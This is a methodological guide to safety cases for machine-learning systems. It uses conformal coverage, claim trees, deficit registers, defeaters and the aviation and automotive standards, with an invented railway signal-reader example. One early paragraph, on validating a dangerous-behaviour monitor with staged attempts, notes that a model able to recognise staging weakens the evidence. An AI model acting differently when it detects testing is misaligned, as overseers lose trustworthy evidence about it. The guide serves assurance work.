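Conformal evidence can support a claim about how often one frozen system makes errors on a defined population of prompts, if the claimed rate is a few percent or more and the claim names who judges what counts as an error. For example, the log assistant's developers might claim that when release 2 is used at one depot for questions about camera faults, at most 5% of its summaries contain a false claim, as judged by an engineer who reads the original reports. They could support this with 95% confidence by checking 59 fresh summaries and finding no false claims, or by checking 181 and finding false claims in at most four. They should draw the summaries at random from real use, and report how many were empty and how many true claims the filter deleted.

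Developers can also support a limited claim about a monitor that watches for dangerous behaviour. If the monitor catches all of 59 staged attempts at such behaviour that developers did not use to tune it, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of attempts of that kind. They need a separate argument that real attempts would resemble the staged ones, and that argument is weaker if the model under test can recognise the staging.

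As with the recorded signals, people can use scores to choose which answers to check first. In the conjecture experiment, the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine it solved.

Conformal results do not support the claim that a general-purpose model will not cause a catastrophe, or that an agent's whole task is safe because each step has high coverage. They also cannot show that a model's probabilities are calibrated on questions whose answers nobody can check.

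## Writing the argument and recording its deficits

The signal reader's coverage affects the train's safety only through the driver, the action rule, the operating domain and the monitoring plan. A safety case has to connect all of these. The developers can do this with a list of claims, which a railway engineer can read without learning a special notation.

### The signal reader's argument in full

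The argument below concerns one hazard, in which the train acts on a wrong reading and the driver does not correct it. Unnecessary braking needs a separate argument. Each claim supports the one it is indented under, and its evidence follows. The whole example, including the results, is invented.

- Top claim: on the named line, drivers leave a wrong reading by release 3 of the signal reader uncorrected at most once in 100,000 hours of running.
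  - Claim 1 (target): the railway meets that rate if the prediction set omits the true aspect for at most 0.05% of signals.
    - Evidence: a line plan showing 20 signals an hour, and simulator trials in which drivers corrected all of 3,000 wrong readings.
  - Claim 2 (coverage): inside the operating domain, the set omits the true aspect for at most 0.04% of signals.
    - Claim 2.1: the developers set the threshold without reusing data. Evidence: a protocol dated before anyone computed a score, a log of who opened the images, and a threshold at the largest score from 270 calibration runs.
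    - Claim 2.2: audited misses amount to at most 0.035% of signals. Evidence: one miss in 270 other runs (40,500 signals), and tests of a lens check that stops a faulty run before its fourth miss.
    - Claim 2.3: the calibration and audit runs are exchangeable with runs in service. Evidence: random selection of ordinary services over a full year, the same type of camera and lens, and a trial that calibrated on three seasons and audited on winter.
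    - Claim 2.4: wrong labels hide at most 0.005% more. Evidence: agreement between the interlocking's log and a person who read each image.
    - Claim 2.5: the set omits stop for at most 0.05% of signals at stop in dry daylight, and at most 0.08% in rain or darkness. Evidence: one miss in 24,000 audited signals at stop.
  - Claim 3 (action): if the set contains the true aspect, the function's action is safe.
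    - Claim 3.1: for all ten pairs of aspects, the response to the more restrictive aspect is also safe under the other. Evidence: braking calculations and a review by signalling engineers.
    - Claim 3.2: the software follows the rule for every possible set and stops the train if the set is empty. Evidence: a test of all 32 sets.
    - Claim 3.3: the function assumes stop if the camera finds no signal where the map shows one. Evidence: a test at every signal on the map with the camera covered.
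  - Claim 4 (operating domain): at most 0.01% of signals in service fall outside the domain without the function noticing.
    - Evidence: an inventory of every lamp on the line, automatic limits on speed and visibility, and a rule that assumes stop when the sun is low.
  - Claim 5 (monitoring): if the miss rate rises tenfold, the railway switches the reader off after about a week of running on one train, or about a day if the fault affects the fleet.
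    - Evidence: the monitoring plan, replayed on recorded signals with simulated faults.

Claims 2 and 4 share the 0.05% that claim 1 allows. Claim 2.2 counts runs rather than signals because the signals on one run share a lens and a day's weather. One run with a miss out of 270 gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.75% of runs contain a miss. Each run passes 150 signals, and the lens check limits misses to three per run, so at the same confidence the miss rate is at most 0.0175 × 3/150, or 0.035%.

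### Where each doubt belongs

Many developers draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of diagram symbols that Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) summarise in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. GSN calls a claim a goal and a piece of evidence a solution. A strategy divides a goal into smaller goals until solutions support each of them directly. Context goes beside the goal it defines. For claim 2.2, the context is the definition of a miss, the named line and the 200 metres of visibility. Assumptions also go beside a goal, and the signal reader's case might assume, for example, that a separate argument deals with brake failures.

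Developers should present exchangeability as a claim with evidence, not put it in an assumption box. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence laboratory describe an assumption as a claim asserted without justification. If a developer treats exchangeability this way, the assessor has nothing to examine. In the signal reader's argument, exchangeability is claim 2.3, with records as evidence.

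Statements about confidence go on the lines between the boxes of the argument diagram. Hawkins and colleagues separate the safety argument from the confidence argument, and they mark a line with an assurance claim point, which refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument that justifies that connection.

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use these marks to look for weak points in arguments about machine learning. They examine asserted context (whether the background information is valid), asserted solution (whether the evidence is sound and relevant to the claim) and asserted inference (whether the conclusion follows).

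Exchangeability is a question of asserted context, because the audit result describes service only if the audited runs resemble service.

Calibration-set size belongs under asserted solution because it limits how much the evidence can show. With 270 calibration runs, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 run in 90 contains a miss. Monitoring blindness also belongs under asserted solution, because a year without alarms is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

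Marginal coverage creates a gap in asserted inference. Claim 2.5 does not follow from claim 2, so it needs its own audit. Claim 3 also has to justify the inference from a prediction set that contains the truth to a safe action.

One claim can be weak in all three places. Burton and Herd give the example of a pedestrian detector with a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. The developers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely (context), have few such images to test the monitor on (solution), and do not know how many of the detector's failures come from unfamiliar images (inference).

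They also grade each doubt on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. The levels concern chance variation, the statistical confidence in a measurement, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. Doubts about the size of the calibration set belong to the second level, and more runs reduce them. Doubts about unlisted shifts belong to the third and fourth levels, where more runs of the same kind hardly help. A developer who doubles the calibration set to answer a question about new lamp types is treating a third- or fourth-level doubt as a second-level one.

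Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the model or the task and its environment are well understood. If neither is, they considered such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. Nobody can fully explain the signal reader's network, but its task is simple, with five aspects on one line. A language model that answers any prompt meets neither condition.

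### The deficit register

The developers keep one table of everything that still lowers confidence in the argument. Each row names someone who can accept what remains.

| Deficit | Claim | Size, if known | Countermeasure | What remains | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service may differ from the audited runs in ways nobody listed | 2.3 | Unknown; if the reader misread a new 1% of signals, the miss rate would be about 1% | Runs from a full year, winter audit, monitoring | For the first trains that meet the change, the driver is the only barrier | Railway's safety director |
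| The lens check may fail | 2.2 | It caught all 299 staged faults, so at most 1% get past it; if those runs missed every signal, the total miss rate could reach 0.067% | Drivers switch the reader off after two wrong readings in a run | Gradual loss of sharpness that nobody staged | Fleet engineer |
| Glare may dazzle the driver as well as the camera | 1 | Six times the target hazard rate if 1 miss in 20 also impairs the driver | Function assumes stop in low sun | Headlights at night, fatigue | Head of train operations |
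| Too few signals at stop in rain and darkness | 2.5 | Upper limits of 0.073% and 0.071%, against 0.05%; both treat signals as independent | A larger audit, counted by run | Up to 1.5 times the intended rate until then, or more if misses cluster | Head of train operations |
| Both sources of labels may share an error | 2.4 | The allowance is 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent | A third person reads a random sample | Signals whose log entry and appearance mislead in the same way | Independent assessor |
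| Alarms may stay silent after a harmful change | 5 | No known rate for neural networks | One bet for each aspect, and a direct count of misses | A day's delay in labels; 0.14 expected hazardous events if the whole fleet's miss rate rises tenfold | Railway's safety director |
| Temporary signals are not on the map | 3.3 | Depends on the year's engineering works | Drivers switch the reader off near works | Signals that nobody announced | Infrastructure manager |
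| Someone may tamper with a lamp | 2.3 | No upper limit | Inspections; driver's own reading | The first train to pass | Railway's safety director |

The lens row totals 0.067%, above the target of 0.05%. The register shows that figure even though claim 2.2 reports 0.035%. The fleet engineer can accept the higher figure because a run that misses all 150 signals is an extreme case that a driver would probably notice. An assessor may disagree and ask for more staged faults.

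The developers should not accept their own deficits. Whoever accepts a deficit needs the authority to withdraw the reader, and should sign again whenever the size of the deficit changes. A deficit should stay in the register until new evidence closes it, because accepting it does not remove it.

### Defeaters

A register contains only the doubts people have thought of, so reviewers also need a way to look for others. Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates around defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported. A defeater can be rebutting, which is a reason to believe the claim is false, or undercutting, which is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

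Claim 3.1 has a rebutting defeater. The calculations assume that the train brakes at 0.5 m/s², so it can stop within 200 metres from about 50 km/h. In autumn, fallen leaves can make the rails slippery. If braking falls to 0.25 m/s², the train needs about 390 metres from that speed, and can stop within 200 metres only from 36 km/h or less. The claim is then false for part of the year. The developers could answer by lowering the autumn speed limit for trains approaching a signal after a caution. They would then need to add a claim about the lower limit and evidence that the software applies it.

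A reviewer might raise an undercutting defeater for the top claim by pointing out that, where two tracks run side by side, the camera could read the signal for the other track. The prediction set could contain the true aspect of that signal, and the audit might count the reading as a success. This would matter even if all 40,500 audited readings were correct, because the doubt is about whether the five claims cover every way the hazard can occur. The argument needs another claim under claim 3, that the function matches each signal to the train's own track, supported by tests at every place where tracks run in parallel.

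The templates have a place for this second kind of doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues use the Claims, Argument, Evidence notation instead of GSN. In it, each time a claim is divided, a side claim justifies why the parts are enough. The signal reader's argument has no side claim under the top claim, which makes the omission harder to notice.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking several sources of doubt, such as hazards missing from the case, personal bias and tests with too little coverage. They also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. A counter-case works best if someone other than the developers writes it. They presented parts of their own templates at two workshops for outside experts to criticize. The templates are meant to support users' own thinking, so merely filling in the blanks defeats their purpose.

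The templates also include a pattern that starts with a claim held at some confidence, lists the doubts (defeaters) about it, and ends with a revised confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of the revised confidence a research topic. They expect that in many cases reviewers will judge qualitatively that the answered defeaters no longer matter.

### Putting a number on the whole case

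The 95% confidence attached to each limit in the signal reader's argument cannot replace that judgement, because it applies to one limit at a time. If five limits each hold with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all five hold together is only 75%.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculate the probability that a stated property of a working system holds, which they call an assurance measure. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway, and the property is that it stays within 2 metres of the line. A statistical model combines a neural network's estimates of position and heading, a check for unusual images, and the model's own estimate of the aircraft's previous position to give probabilities for the true position now and over the next two seconds. In one simulated scenario,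 the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the line was about 95%. If the probability that it is outside that limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer counts as true, and the system can slow the aircraft or stop it.

The measure can catch errors that the network misses. In one test, the network was trained only on images taken in clear weather and then tested in overcast midday conditions. It detected just 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the line, while the model detected 99%. However, the model also classified 20% of acceptable positions as violations. All the tests were simulations, and the 30% limit came from engineering judgement.

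This number describes one property at one moment, so it belongs with claim 5 as a monitor. It does not measure the strength of the argument. Asaadi and colleagues chose this narrower use because earlier attempts to score the argument relied on subjective inputs that are hard to validate.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine several kinds of evidence into one failure rate. Let t be the upper limit on the failure rate from testing, s the chance that an input lies outside the intended use, d the share of dangerous errors that the system detects while running, and g the share of outside inputs that it detects. Then

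undetected failures ≤ t × (1 − s) × (1 − d) + s × (1 − g).

The paper writes the first two brackets as (1 − s − d), which makes almost no difference. Like the uncertainty wrapper, it counts every undetected input from outside the intended use as a failure. In its example, a car may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and each kind of evidence changes how well the network has to perform in the test.

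| Evidence included, added in turn | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of inputs lie outside the intended use | 0.15% |
| The system detects at least 30% of dangerous errors | 0.21% |
| A GPS check finds about half of the outside inputs | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Based on testing alone, the network could miss up to 148 of 100,000 stop signs at the chosen confidence level of 99.99%. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, that limit falls to 63. Kläs and colleagues give no credit for advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because no representative sample of such inputs exists to test them on.

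The signal reader's argument follows the same method. If the developers had ignored wrong labels and unnoticed signals outside the domain, 188 audit runs with one miss would have seemed enough. Allowing 0.015% for these two sources of error raised the number to 270. The developers have to make this calculation before the audit.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to neural networks, starts from a belief held before testing. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior for every possible miss rate. The conservative version asks only for something that the developers can defend, such as a confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε. It then takes the least favourable prior that agrees with this. For a limit E on the miss rate, that prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above E, where a bad reader is hardest to catch. After n independent signals without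 a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most E is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − E)ⁿ).

With E = 0.05%, ε = 0.01% and 5,990 signals, a prior confidence of 10% rises to 55%, 50% rises to 92%, and 80% rises to 98%. A prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely would give 95%, which is more than the developers can justify if their actual prior confidence is 50%. Zhao and colleagues warn that such uniform priors add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic. Their own method still assumes independent demands, a constant failure rate and an unchanging mix of inputs, so the deficit in claim 2.3 also applies to it.

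Critics object that any such number reflects only the doubts someone included. Burton and Herd note that methods for scoring a whole argument depend on reliable confidence values for its parts, which are themselves uncertain and subjective. Even a small omission can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an unlisted change that would raise the signal reader's miss rate to 1%. The expected miss rate would be about 0.1%, twice the target, even if every calculation in the case were correct.

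But leaving a doubt out of the calculation treats it as zero. A developer who tests on data with wrong labels and reports only the test result has in effect assumed that every label is correct. Zhao and colleagues add that anyone who bases a decision on a safety case has to judge how far to trust its claims, whether or not they use numbers.

This reply works for doubts that someone can bound, such as wrong labels or unlisted lamps on a line with a good inventory, but not for changes that nobody has imagined, which a verbal judgement and a formula both omit. The developers should therefore present numbers for the parts with the register, but no single confidence figure for the whole. A pessimistic calculation that misses the target is a good reason to reject a case, but one that meets it is a weaker reason to accept the case, because the unlisted doubts remain.

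### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies it to a camera that finds traffic signs. Developers have to define the input space, justify that their requirements for the network achieve the vehicle's safety requirements, and analyse their datasets for weaknesses. They also have to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle about any part of the input space where the network falls short. These duties match claims 1, 2.3 and 4, and the register is a convenient place to record the shortfalls.

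The example treats probability less thoroughly. The network must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Where no sign exists, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". If that probability is the network's own score, the requirement means little unless the score is calibrated. Hawkins derives two requirements for the network, and both concern mean average precision, a combined measure of detection quality, rather than calibration. A developer who relied on prediction sets would have to add a coverage requirement that specifies the unit and confidence level.

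The example also shows that a dataset can meet a relevance requirement without supporting a coverage claim. The images came from German roads, but the vehicle is meant for British ones. The developers removed signs not found in Britain and argued that the two cameras perform comparably. That may be enough for training, but German images are not exchangeable with British ones, so a coverage figure from them would need a test on British roads. The verification set also contains extra images of extreme conditions, so its average miss rate is not the rate on the road.

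In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved from research reports towards rules. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project by EASA and the company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021. The report is not binding, but it is specific about uncertainty estimates. Developers should say which repeated measurements a stated confidence refers to. They should always analyse calibration carefully, especially if later software uses the network's scores to track objects over time. The design data and the operational data must be independent samples from the same operating space, and developers should check that good averages do not hide weak regions. The report sets no numerical limit on calibration error.

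Cima and colleagues also doubt that a monitor can make up for a network without guarantees. Recognising an unsafe situation may be as hard as the original task, and even a perfect monitor can only show when the network has failed. For the signal reader, claim 5 therefore cannot replace claim 2.

EASA paid outside contractors to research practical ways of meeting its guidance on AI, and Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tested methods could isolate even some of these factors, and all of them needed expert analysis. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a tool that appears to settle claim 2.3 with a single score.

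In November 2025, the Spanish aviation news site Aviacionaldia reported that EASA had begun formal rulemaking on AI (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for both kinds of system, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA, the detailed specifications respond to requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Since these are proposals, an applicant has to check which parts EASA has adopted before citing them in a safety case.

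### Ten questions for an assessor

1. Does the main claim name one release, one operating domain, one unit and one confidence level, and what test result would refute it?
2. Who measured the driver's failure rate, and did the trials include the conditions in which the camera also fails?
3. When did the developers fix the threshold rule and the size of the audit, and who had opened the images before then?
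4. How many separate runs, cameras and seasons produced the signals?
5. What is the miss rate for signals at stop in each condition, and does the upper limit allow for the number of conditions that the developers examined?
6. What evidence shows that service resembles the audit, and what would the miss rate be if 1% of signals did not?
7. For every set that the reader can return, has someone shown that the resulting action is safe for each aspect in it?
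8. How many needless stops does the reader cause, and do drivers still respond to its warnings after several months?
9. Which harmful change would set off no alarm, and how many signals would trains pass before labels revealed it?
10. Which deficit would reverse the decision to accept the case if it were twice as large as recorded, and has someone with the power to withdraw the system signed for it?
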